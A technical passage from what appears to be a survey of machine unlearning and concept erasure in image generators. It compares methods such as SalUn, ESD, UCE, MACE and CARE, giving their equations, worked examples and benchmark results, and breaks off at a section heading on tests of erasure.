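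With half of the training data forgotten, SalUn's average gap from retraining was 2.65. Plain relabelling had a gap of 6.65 in the main results and 4.95 in the appendix, which repeats its scores from the 10% test. But SalUn's accuracy on the retain set fell to 94.28%, while plain relabelling kept 99.55%. SalUn also matched retraining less closely on harder data, with a gap of 7.54 on CIFAR-100 when forgetting 10%.

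The classifier result has held up. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 10% test with five random seeds and measured a gap of 1.21 for SalUn, the smallest of the nine existing methods compared. The paper's own method, which discards weak directions in each layer's gradient instead of individual weights, had a gap of 1.10.

### What the mask contributes

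Adding the mask to other methods helped some more than others. In the 10% test, it reduced the gap from 3.78 to 2.37 for fine-tuning, but only from 4.12 to 4.06 for gradient ascent.

Bai and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a mask should help. The full update to a weight is the sum of a forgetting part and a retaining part. If these are +5 and −4.8, the sum is 0.2, and moving the weight in either direction helps one aim and harms the other. Freezing weights with small updates therefore avoids many of these conflicts. The argument fits SalUn only loosely, because SalUn computes its mask from the forget set alone and cannot detect when two large parts nearly cancel.

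Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether SalUn's mask affects forgetting. They relabelled one class to make classifiers forget it, using SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size or no mask, and kept everything else the same. They could recover the forgotten class equally well from the network's internal representations in all three cases. On CIFAR-10, recovery was about 52 percentage points higher than for a retrained model. The masks made little difference because about 92% of the squared gradient was already in the final layers, and SalUn's masks for different classes selected many of the same weights.

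On the airplane generator, by contrast, Fan and colleagues found that a random mask produced some images of pure noise and made images of other classes worse. Both results can be right, because Habbati and colleagues measured how much information a classifier retained, whereas Fan and colleagues judged the quality of sample images. The mask may preserve a generator's other outputs without making the unlearning more thorough, but confirming that would require a matched test on a generator.

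### Results on generators

Fan and colleagues scored generators by using a separate image classifier to measure how often pictures made for the forgotten class did not show that class. For the other classes, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better.

On the CIFAR-10 generator, SalUn and retraining both reached 100% forgetting, with similar FIDs of 11.21 and 11.69. (The accompanying text puts SalUn's forgetting 0.84 points below 100%, which contradicts the table.) SalUn needed 1,000 training steps, compared with 80,000 for retraining. ESD, the method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trains the generator to steer away from a prompt. It also reached 100% forgetting, but with a worse FID of 17.37.

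The larger test used Stable Diffusion and Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes such as churches, golf balls and parachutes. Fan and colleagues erased one class at a time, then prompted the model with "an image of" and the class name. The average forgetting rate was 99.82% for SalUn, with an FID of 1.22, and 99.40% for ESD, with an FID of 1.49. Forget-Me-Not, which suppresses the prompt's cross-attention maps, reached only 42.54%, with an FID of 1.30. SalUn's advantage over ESD is small, and ESD had the better FID for four of the ten classes.

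### A different standard of success

SalUn's 2.85% in the classifier test and 99.82% on Imagenette are both good results, but they measure different things. The 2.85% is the share of forgotten training pictures that the unlearned classifier labelled wrongly. The target was the retrained model's 5.24%, so a score near 100% would have been a bad result. The 99.82% is the share of newly generated pictures in which a separate classifier did not find the erased class. Fan and colleagues did not retrain a model for Imagenette, to save computation, and the goal there was the highest possible score.

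*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) states the generator standard formally. Let G(q) be the picture generated from prompt q, F a recognition model and c* the erased concept. Then:

- F(G(q)) ≠ c* for every prompt q that contains c*
- F(G(q)) = c for every prompt q that contains another concept c

Neither condition involves training data. The two standards agree for the CIFAR-10 generator because the forget set contained every airplane, so a model retrained without it could no longer generate one. They differ when the forget set is only a sample of the concept or was never in the training data.

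For example, to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, Fan and colleagues used the model itself to generate 800 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" as the forget set, and 800 of clothed people as the retain set. They trained the model to treat the nude prompt like the clothed one. On a standard list of inappropriate prompts, the resulting model produced fewer pictures with nudity than ESD or Forget-Me-Not. But the original training data contained none of the 800 forgotten pictures, so retraining without them would have changed nothing. The request makes sense only as pattern removal, for which the reference model would be one trained without any nudity.

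Even a model retrained on curated data might not score 100%. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) note in *eval-unlearn* that such retraining is often ineffective as well as expensive, because generators can combine things they have learned into something absent from their training data. A perfect score can therefore exceed what retraining would achieve. A developer may want that for harmful content, but the score measures suppression and does not establish that the influence of any training data has gone.

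A generator can also meet the standard for generators by producing broken pictures, since a recognition model will not find an airplane in pure noise. FID does not reflect this failure when researchers compute it only on the other classes. Fan and colleagues suspected that ESD scored 100% on CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures of the forgotten class were poor.

### How SalUn compares with later methods

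Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, a team that overlaps with SalUn's, built a larger test from pictures of 20 objects in 60 artistic styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these pictures, erased one style or object at a time with each of nine methods, and used classifiers to check the output. For objects, the results were:

| Method | Erased object absent | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
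|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| SalUn | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |

SalUn erased slightly less than ESD but did far less damage. After ESD, the classifier mostly labeled the pictures as sea or trees, because they no longer contained a clear object. SalUn replaced the erased objects with 11 different ones, as expected from a loss that pairs each concept with a random substitute.

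SalUn did much worse when the target was a combination, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, suppressing it only 42.21% of the time. ESD suppressed it 91.42% of the time, but afterwards the model correctly drew other objects in the same style only 4.88% of the time.

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) ranks SalUn second on the same object test, with an average of 94.28% over the three measures, against 95.33% for the best new method. The SalUn figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024, so they were apparently reused rather than measured again.

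A newer test was less favorable to SalUn. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) used 13 methods to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and measured the effects on related and unrelated concepts separately. SalUn suppressed the target in 93.7% of pictures whose prompt named it and kept 90.2% of unrelated concepts, but only 58.4% of related ones, such as donkeys after it erased horses. Three other methods (TRUST, CPE and AdvUnlearn) had better averages than SalUn on all three measures.

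None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90% on forgetting and above 80% on related concepts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the internal activations for related concepts. Under assumptions about how activations affect the image, they prove that robustly erasing one concept must disturb those that overlap with it. The evidence that overlap explains SalUn's own damage is weak, because the correlation between overlap and the share of related concepts SalUn kept was only −0.2 over five additional targets.

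The choice of concepts to keep probably explains much of the difference from the 2024 results. A test with 20 varied objects includes few closely related concepts, and SalUn's retain loss directly protects only what is in the retain set. The two studies also started from different versions of Stable Diffusion, one of which had been fine-tuned on the test's own images.

### Removing particular pictures

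Retraining is still the natural standard when someone asks for a specific training picture to be removed from a generator, for example because the model reproduces it. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) studies this task, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. SalUn does not fit the task because its loss needs a substitute concept c′, and a generator that takes no prompt has no concepts to swap. Even with prompts, redirecting a name would change everything the name can produce, not just the one picture.

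Their method, SISS (subtracted importance sampled scores), starts from simple arithmetic. Let X be the n training pictures and A the k pictures to remove. Then:

average loss on the rest = n/(n − k) · (average loss on X) − k/(n − k) · (average loss on A)

Minimizing the left side is ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. The right side is the same quantity written as training on the full dataset combined with gradient ascent on the images to remove. SISS gives the ascent term extra weight, set so that its gradient is about a tenth the size of the training term's. This speeds up forgetting and keeps the ascent term from outweighing the training term.

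Computing the right side directly takes two runs of the network per step, one on a noisy picture from X and one on a noisy picture from A. SISS needs only one run. It picks one picture from each set, adds noise to one of the two at random, and compares the network's prediction with the noise that would have turned each picture into the noisy one. It weights each comparison according to how likely that picture was to have produced the noisy version.

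Alberti and colleagues tried this on three models. The first generates celebrity faces, and they removed six training faces, one at a time. To test the result, they partly covered the original face with noise, had the model restore it, and scored the similarity to the original. The score was 0.87 both before unlearning and after fine-tuning on the retain set. SISS reduced it to 0.36 and slightly improved the FID, from 30.3 to 25.1. Gradient ascent reduced it to 0.02 but ruined the model, with an FID of 334.3.

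The second model drew handwritten digits, and Alberti and colleagues had mixed one picture of a T-shirt into its training data at a rate of 1%. This was the only one of the three tests with a retrained model. The original model drew the T-shirt 0.74% of the time. Both SISS and retraining reduced this to zero, but SISS took 300 steps and retraining took 117,500. The T-shirt's negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns the picture a lower probability, rose from 1.00 to 6.17 with retraining and to 8.09 with SISS. Alberti and colleagues count the higher value as an improvement, but it overshoots if the aim is to match the retrained model.

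The third was Stable Diffusion, with 45 prompts that each made it reproduce a training picture. SISS needs examples to keep as well as examples to remove, but each prompt had only one training picture, so Alberti and colleagues generated 128 pictures per prompt and sorted them into copies and non-copies. For prompts that produced only copies, the researchers first had to add or delete words by hand until the output varied, which they describe as hard to automate. They counted a prompt as a success if none of 16 new pictures was a copy and image quality stayed above a set level. SISS succeeded on nearly 90% of the prompts. They had no retrained model to compare against, so they again measured how rarely the unwanted picture appeared.

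Later papers propose new methods for the same task. In *ReTrack*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) redirect the denoising process from the removed picture towards its nearest neighbours in the training data, and report a better balance between forgetting and image quality than earlier methods. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) addresses the problem that removed pictures can reappear when further removal requests follow.

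## Erasing a concept by editing how a generator follows its prompt

SalUn and similar methods need a set of pictures to forget and a set to keep. But when a painter asks the owner of an image generator to stop it from imitating her, the owner may have only her name, because nobody knows which of several billion training pictures taught the model her style. Some methods built for generators therefore start from the concept's name, sometimes with a few pictures generated by the model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* contrasts this approach with unlearning methods that assume an identifiable set of training examples. The name-based methods aim to remove a pattern with a discovery rate of zero, and most try to do this by changing how the model responds to the name in a prompt.

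### Training a model to steer away from a word

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It begins with a statement of which pictures should become less likely. Let P(x) be the original model's probability of producing picture x, and let P(c|x) be the probability that x shows the concept c. The edited model should follow

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

Dividing by P(c|x) makes pictures that show the concept less likely relative to all the others, and η sets how strongly. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x gives

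∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η ∇log P(c|x)

By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). The factor P(c) does not depend on the picture, so ∇log P(c|x) = ∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x). At any given noise level, a diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to a gradient of this kind, so predictions can replace the gradients:

target = ε(no prompt) − η[ε(c) − ε(no prompt)]

The bracket is the one from classifier-free guidance with its sign reversed. Training repeats three steps:

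1. The edited model starts generating a picture from the prompt c and stops partway, leaving a half-finished picture x_t.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in x_t twice, once with the prompt c and once without a prompt, and the program combines the predictions into the target.
3. Gradient descent moves the edited model's own prediction for c towards the target, using the squared difference as the loss.

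A thousand such updates are enough, and they use no training images. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 at some point without a prompt and 0.5 when prompted with the concept. For η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. If the edited model reaches this target and still predicts 0.2 without a prompt, guidance with w = 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.7, compared with 1.1 for the original model. Guidance now pushes the picture away from the concept instead of strengthening it.

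At the usual setting of η = 1, ESD's target is as far from the blank-prompt prediction as the concept's original prediction was, but on the opposite side, and ESD never specifies what should appear instead of the concept. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, describes ESD as remapping the concept to a blank prompt, which would correspond to η = 0.

Raising η erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to images of other things. When ESD erased nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% of cases and cut accuracy by 34%.

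### Which layers to train

ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the noise-predicting network. ESD-u trains the network's other layers. The layers are split this way because cross-attention contributes to generating a car mainly when the prompt contains the word "car", while the other layers contribute whether or not the prompt mentions cars.

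ESD-x is therefore suited to erasing a named style. After it erased Van Gogh's style, the model's imitations of other artists changed little, whereas ESD-u also removed features of Van Gogh's style from those imitations. In a small user study, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works averaged 3.85, the original model's imitations 3.21, and pictures made after applying ESD-x 1.12.

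Erasing nudity calls for ESD-u because nudity often appears when the prompt does not ask for it. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD-u reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data filtered to exclude explicit images, still made 417. The two versions differ in more than their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, but it suggests that filtering and retraining would leave some nudity behind.

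Objects were harder to erase. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested ESD-u on the ten Imagenette classes, one at a time. On average, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, while accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. The classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of pictures after erasure, because the edit tended to remove crosses and leave the building. Fan and colleagues later got a much higher forgetting rate from ESD on the same ten classes, presumably with different settings, so an ESD score is hard to interpret without knowing the variant and strength used.

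### Overwriting a concept with a broader one

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) first tried the direct approach of maximising the training loss on pictures of the target. The model drifted towards noise, and its pictures of other things also got worse, as with gradient ascent on the airplane generator. When the target was R2D2, for example, pictures of the robot BB8 got worse.

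Their method, Concept Ablation, instead requires the user to choose an anchor, a broader or similar concept to put in the target's place. "Grumpy Cat" becomes "cat", and a Van Gogh becomes a painting. The program generates 1,000 pictures from 200 prompts about cats and makes a second copy of each prompt with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". It then adds noise to each picture and minimises

‖ε(x_t | "a cute little cat") − ε(x_t | "a cute little Grumpy Cat")‖

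The program holds the first prediction fixed and changes only the second. An ordinary training loss on cat pictures keeps the model's output for "cat" from changing too, which could otherwise happen because the target phrase contains that word.

SalUn's loss for generators has nearly the same form as Concept Ablation's, but SalUn adds noise to pictures of the target rather than pictures of the anchor. Kumari and colleagues tried both and found that target pictures worked slightly better for styles and worse for specific characters.

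The procedure takes about five minutes per concept. It can also stop a model from copying memorised pictures, using paraphrases of the original caption as anchors. For eight captions that made Stable Diffusion copy a training picture, the average share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. But Kumari and colleagues report that after they ablated Van Gogh, a prompt for a "starry night painting" still produced his picture, and the model rendered Monet's style slightly worse.

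### Solving for the new weights

ESD and Concept Ablation both train by gradient descent. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate the new weights directly. Their method, UCE, edits the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V. Let W_old be either matrix and c_i the text vector of a concept to erase. UCE looks for a new matrix W that gives c_i the output v_i* = W_old c_i*, where c_i* is the vector of a replacement. For every concept c_j on a list to preserve, the output should stay the same. The loss adds up the squared errors:

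L(W) = Σ_erase ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_preserve ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero and moving the terms with W to the left gives

W (Σ_erase c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_preserve c_j c_jᵀ) = Σ_erase v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_preserve W_old c_j c_jᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the matrix in brackets gives W. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space, so UCE also preserves one extra vector along each coordinate axis. The calculation takes less than a minute. UCE replaces a style with a generic word such as "art", and nudity with the empty prompt.

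On the same ten objects, the classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of pictures after UCE, compared with 12.6% after ESD-u. UCE's accuracy on the other classes was 79.8%, compared with 78.2% for the original model. UCE was weaker on nudity, reducing detections by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same test. Editing only cross-attention has less effect on content that appears without being named in the prompt.

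### How an edit reaches concepts nobody listed

A two-dimensional example shows where collateral damage comes from. Let W_old be the identity matrix, so that every concept's output equals its text vector. The target is (1,0), its replacement is (0,1), and the only concept to preserve is (0,1) itself. The two listed vectors already span the plane, so no extra ones are needed. The matrix in brackets is the identity, and the solution is

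W = (0 0; 1 1)

with rows (0,0) and (1,1). It sends the target (1,0) to (0,1), as intended, and leaves (0,1) where it was. Both errors are zero. Now take a related concept at (0.6, 0.8) that is on neither list. Its output moves to (0, 1.4). The edit has removed everything it shared with the target and added the same amount of the replacement.

Adding the related concept to the preserve list only partly solves the problem. The least-squares solution then has rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0.82, 0.76). The related concept moves only half as far, to (0.3, 1.1). But the target now lands at (0.18, 0.82), so a trace of it remains, and (0,1) moves to (0.24, 0.76). Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which makes it easier to erase and preserve the right concepts together, but this gets harder as the lists grow.

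When the target has length 1 and is perpendicular to every preserved vector, as in the first example, an unlisted concept u moves by

(cᵀu) · (v* − W_old c)

The first factor is the overlap between u and the target, and the second is the gap between the outputs for the replacement and the target. So damage should concentrate on related concepts, and a replacement closer to the target should cause less of it. For example, sending (1,0) to (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0,1) reduces the related concept's shift from 0.85 to 0.54. The formula covers one layer, and many nonlinear layers follow, so whether pictures behave this way has to be tested.

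### Choosing the replacement

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased 25 ImageNet classes one at a time. The classes came from five groups, such as dog breeds and musical instruments. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of each class to see which classes a classifier could still find.

With the empty prompt as the replacement, erasing a class mostly damaged related classes. Erasing the English springer made the model worse at drawing other dogs but left most vehicles and buildings unaffected. Erasing class A could also hurt class B more than erasing B hurt A. Two classes, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), got worse no matter which class the researchers erased. The original model drew them correctly only about 60% of the time, so weakly learned concepts seem to be easily damaged even when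 they have little to do with the erased one.

Bui and colleagues then compared replacements for the same target. Synonyms did the least damage but also erased the least. Replacing "garbage truck" with "waste collection vehicle", for example, still points to something that looks like a garbage truck. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Closely related concepts that were not synonyms worked best. Replacing the English springer with the Clumber spaniel preserved more than replacing it with "dog".

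Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, automates the choice by training the edited model ε′ against a search for the replacement r:

min over ε′, max over r: ‖ε′(c) − ε(r)‖² + λ‖ε′(r) − ε(r)‖²

Training lowers both terms, which maps c to the replacement r and keeps r itself intact. The search chooses r to raise both terms. This rules out synonyms of c, which make the first term small, and favors the concepts that the edit disturbs most, which make the second term large and tend to be close relatives of c. The replacement can be a mixture of several words.

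Concept Ablation was less sensitive to the choice of anchor and removed Grumpy Cat with either "British Shorthair" or "Felidae". A close relative may also be a poor anchor for harmful content. The nearest neighbour of one weapon is probably another weapon, so an owner who wants neither has to erase both or accept more damage from a more distant anchor.

### Erasing a hundred concepts

A company may receive hundreds of erasure requests. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase some of 1,000 artists' styles and put the remaining artists on the preserve list. With 100 artists erased, the FID on ordinary captions was 15.09, close to the original 14.49. With 500 erased, the FID was 72.40, and the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell from 31.32 to 21.06. Even with 100 erased, the model generated noticeably different pictures than before from the same prompt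 and random seed. Protecting styles on neither list required preserving about 500 artists.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, identify another problem, which affects even single edits. A text encoder mixes each word's meaning into the words around it. They replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector of the marker that ends the prompt, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. Erasing the word alone therefore leaves copies of the concept in its neighbours. MACE has three stages:

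1. It cleans the neighbouring words with a least-squares edit like UCE's. In a prompt about an airplane, the other words get the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had said "sky".
2. It trains a separate LoRA module for each concept. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) writes a change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones, so that there are far fewer numbers to learn. The loss penalises attention from the target's words to the part of the picture where the object appears. Eight generated pictures per concept are enough.
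3. It merges the modules by solving another least-squares problem. The merged matrix should treat each erased phrase as that phrase's own module would, and treat other text as the original did.

Simply averaging the modules makes them interfere with one another. Training one concept after another risks undoing earlier changes.

The second stage trains mostly on steps 200 to 400 of the 1,000, when the picture is no longer very noisy. At higher noise levels, a portrait of Paul Walker is a vague face that could still become another Paul, so changing the prediction then would damage portraits of other Pauls. Lu and colleagues found that this restriction helps most when the erased names share words and adds little otherwise. They report that MACE can erase 100 concepts and achieves a better balance than earlier methods on objects, celebrities, styles and explicit content, but it performs less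 well in later comparisons.

### Training against prompts that bring the concept back

All these edits start from particular words, so other words or artificial text vectors may still lead to the concept. Adversarially trained erasure searches for such inputs during training. It holds the edited model fixed while it finds an input that makes the model draw the concept again, then erases that input as well and repeats the search on the new model. STEREO alternates between these two steps, and AdvUnlearn also builds adversarial training into the erasure. RECE, a relative of UCE, avoids the training and removes leftover text vectors by repeated closed-form edits.

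*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column below shows the percentage of images generated from ordinary Van Gogh prompts that a style classifier still attributed to him. The other columns measure 30,000 images generated from captions in COCO, a standard photograph collection.

| Method | Van Gogh detected (%) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
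|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 2 | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 12 | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| MACE | 4 | 12.4 | 23.5 |
| RECE | 18 | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| STEREO | 0 | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 14.7 | 26.5 |

The detection scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per method, so the difference between ESD and the methods that scored zero may be a single picture. Adversarial training helps mainly under attack, where STEREO did far better than ESD, but it somewhat reduces image quality. MACE has the best FID but by far the worst match to captions, so relying on either measure alone can be misleading.

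VisualErase, the last row, works from pictures. For each picture z in the target style, an image editor makes a counterpart z′ with the same scene in a realistic style. The program adds noise to the original, z_t = αz + σε, and works out which noise prediction would make the model recover the counterpart:

target = (z_t − αz′)/σ

It trains the model towards this target both with the prompt and without one. Training without a prompt should weaken the model's ability to draw the style even when no word refers to it, which is not a goal of edits tied to a prompt.

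### Rotations instead of additions

UCE adds a correction to the old weights. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* that this affects other concepts because it changes the directions and lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them. In a demonstration with the prompt "cat", halving the weights in the key and value matrices hardly affected the picture, rotating all the columns together changed the animal, and rotating each column separately ruined the image. From these few sample pictures of one concept, they conclude that the columns' directions encode the concept and the angles between them preserve general image quality.

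Their method, OCE, allows only rotations and reflections of the whole matrix, so lengths and angles stay fixed. It solves

minimise ‖PA − B‖² subject to PᵀP = I

The columns of A are the current outputs for the concepts to erase and keep, and the columns of B are the outputs wanted for them. Finding the orthogonal matrix P that brings PA closest to B is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ is UΣVᵀ, the best P is UVᵀ.

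The restriction rules out some edits that UCE can make. In the two-dimensional example, UCE could send (1,0) to (0,1) and leave (0,1) in place. No rotation can do both, because the two vectors have to stay at right angles. The best compromise turns both by 45 degrees, so the target is half erased and the preserved concept moves as well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that exact requirements conflict when there are many targets, so in that case they use a looser requirement on the whole set of directions that the targets occupy. OCE then edits 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

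Other recent edits keep the addition but restrict it. SPEED permits only changes that have little effect on the outputs for concepts that should be kept. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats a UCE-like edit to produce a sparse matrix, one with many zeros.

### Changing generation without retraining

Some methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model makes each picture. Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts a second guidance term from the usual prediction:

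safe prediction = guided prediction − γ[ε(unsafe concept) − ε(no prompt)]

The factor γ is above zero only where the picture seems to be heading towards the unsafe concept. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) object that a phrase like "sexual content" covers several things, and that pushing the entire picture away from all of them distorts harmless parts. Their method divides the concept into families, each with example words, example pictures and a safe alternative, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". It uses attention maps to find the region that matches each family and steers only that region towards the alternative. They also found that common yes-or-no nudity detectors often rate a picture that has collapsed into noise as safe.

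AdaVD edits the value vectors in cross-attention. Let t be the value vector for the target concept and v the value vector for a word in the prompt. If v is similar enough to t, AdaVD subtracts the component of v along t. The weakness is that t may also contain features the target shares with other concepts. Snoopy's vector, for instance, presumably includes features of cartoons in general.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, correct the direction with a small bank of concepts to keep. If the rows of B are the value vectors of M such concepts, their method, CARE, subtracts along

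d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The inverse shrinks the parts of t that are common among the kept concepts. Suppose t = (0.8, 0.6), the one kept concept is (0, 1), and γ = 0.5. Then d = (1.6, 0.4), which lies closer to the first axis than t does. At full strength, subtracting along t removes the target completely but moves the kept concept by 0.6, while subtracting along d moves the kept concept by only 0.24 but leaves 39% of the target's length. Reducing γ gives the kept concepts more protection but erases less of the target.

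Upman and colleagues report these results for erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score measures how closely pictures still match "Snoopy", so lower is better here. The FIDs compare pictures of other subjects before and after the edit.

| Method | Snoopy CLIP score | Mickey Mouse FID | Dog FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.51 | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 25.38 | 38.44 | 27.76 |
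| MACE | 20.78 | 118.01 | 43.27 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 27.84 | 48.12 | 41.95 |
| AdaVD | 20.28 | 5.72 | 2.32 |
| CARE | 19.42 | 4.43 | 1.95 |

Upman and colleagues copied the figures for the other methods from AdaVD's evaluation instead of running those methods again. AdaVD and CARE have an advantage on this measure because they barely act on a prompt that does not resemble the target. Even so, the gap is very large, and MACE's effect on Mickey Mouse suggests that its edit is not precise. CARE's lead over AdaVD is smaller and did not hold in every test. When each method erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE left more of Mickey, scoring 22.55 against AdaVD's 19.93.

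Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these additions, which is one reason for a developer who publishes a model to edit its weights instead. However, Kumari and colleagues point out that a user with the weights can also train the model to produce an erased concept again.

### Edits with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and reconstructs the activations from that list. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. An engineer can then find the features that respond to nudity, set them to zero and pass the reconstructed activations back to the generator, as SAeUron does during generation.

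The extra network slows the generation of every picture. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured the added time on SDXL-Turbo, a generator that needs only one to four steps. SAeUron added 73.3%. Two methods that steer generation without autoencoders, TraSCE and SAFREE, added 125.8% and 14.4% respectively.

Xiahou and colleagues' own method uses the autoencoder only during training. It picks the cross-attention block most closely associated with the concept, records the block's inputs and outputs on a small set of prompts, and uses the autoencoder to suppress the concept's features in those outputs. It then trains that block alone to produce the corrected outputs. The autoencoder is not needed after training, so generation takes no longer than before. On EvalIGMU, a benchmark for unlearning in image generators, they report forgetting rates that are on average 36.34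 percentage points above the best competing method, for four concepts on one-step SDXL-Turbo. Many of the older methods were designed for models that take dozens of steps, so part of the gap may come from the choice of model.

### Transformer and flow-matching generators

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.x, from 2022. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX differ in two ways that matter for erasure. They train by flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity (the direction from noise to image along a straight path) instead of the noise. They also use transformers in which words and image patches attend to one another in a shared layer, so the text no longer enters only through separate cross-attention matrices.

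The change of training objective has turned out to be the smaller obstacle. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) called ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of its flow-matching procedure. But guidance works on velocities with the same arithmetic, so ESD's target carries over with v in place of ε:

v(no prompt) − η[v(c) − v(no prompt)]

*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a baseline that combines this loss with a penalty on attention to the target's words. The baseline trains at two levels, one to erase the target and the other to preserve unrelated concepts. This description matches EraseAnything, which trains LoRA modules for FLUX. Z-Erase is for transformers that process text and image tokens in a single stream. It separates the effects of the two kinds of token so that suppressing a word does less harm to the image. DVE needs no training and removes the part of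 the velocity that points from a replacement concept to the target.

The effect of an edit also depends on the text encoder. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) blanked out parts of the prompt's value vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, blanking the words removed Snoopy, while blanking the end-of-text markers worked better for nudity. Neither reliably removed the concept in FLUX, which uses the T5 encoder. In T5, each word's vector can include information from every other word, so traces of a concept spread across the prompt. This is a worse form of MACE's problem with neighbouring words. Zhou and colleagues therefore represent the target by averaging T5's vectors over the whole phrase, then subtract along that average direction in the values, as AdaVD does. They apply the same idea to video models and to autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece without denoising.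 They edit values because swapping them between a "cat" prompt and a "dog" prompt changed the animal in FLUX's picture, while swapping the keys had little effect.

Closed-form edits also transfer fairly well between types of generator. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE applies to any generator with linear cross-attention projections, whereas MACE depends on a denoising schedule and so does not apply to autoregressive models.

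Few methods cover the newer generators, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, list 22 existing methods and check which model families each method's original paper or official code covers. Nineteen cover Stable Diffusion 1, five cover FLUX, and only one covers Stable Diffusion 3. Their own method, CeFlune, covers all three, as well as Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. It compares how strongly each linear layer responds to the concept's prompt and to empty text, then trains only the layers where the responses differ, which does not require cross-attention.

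## Tests of whether an erased concept is gone

The usual test of concept erasure is to prompt the edited model with the concept's name and count how often the concept appears. A low count could mean that the model has lost the concept, or only that the name no longer leads to it, since a generator draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is gibberish such as "asdf hjasfk". Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two cases in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*

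### Avoidance and destruction

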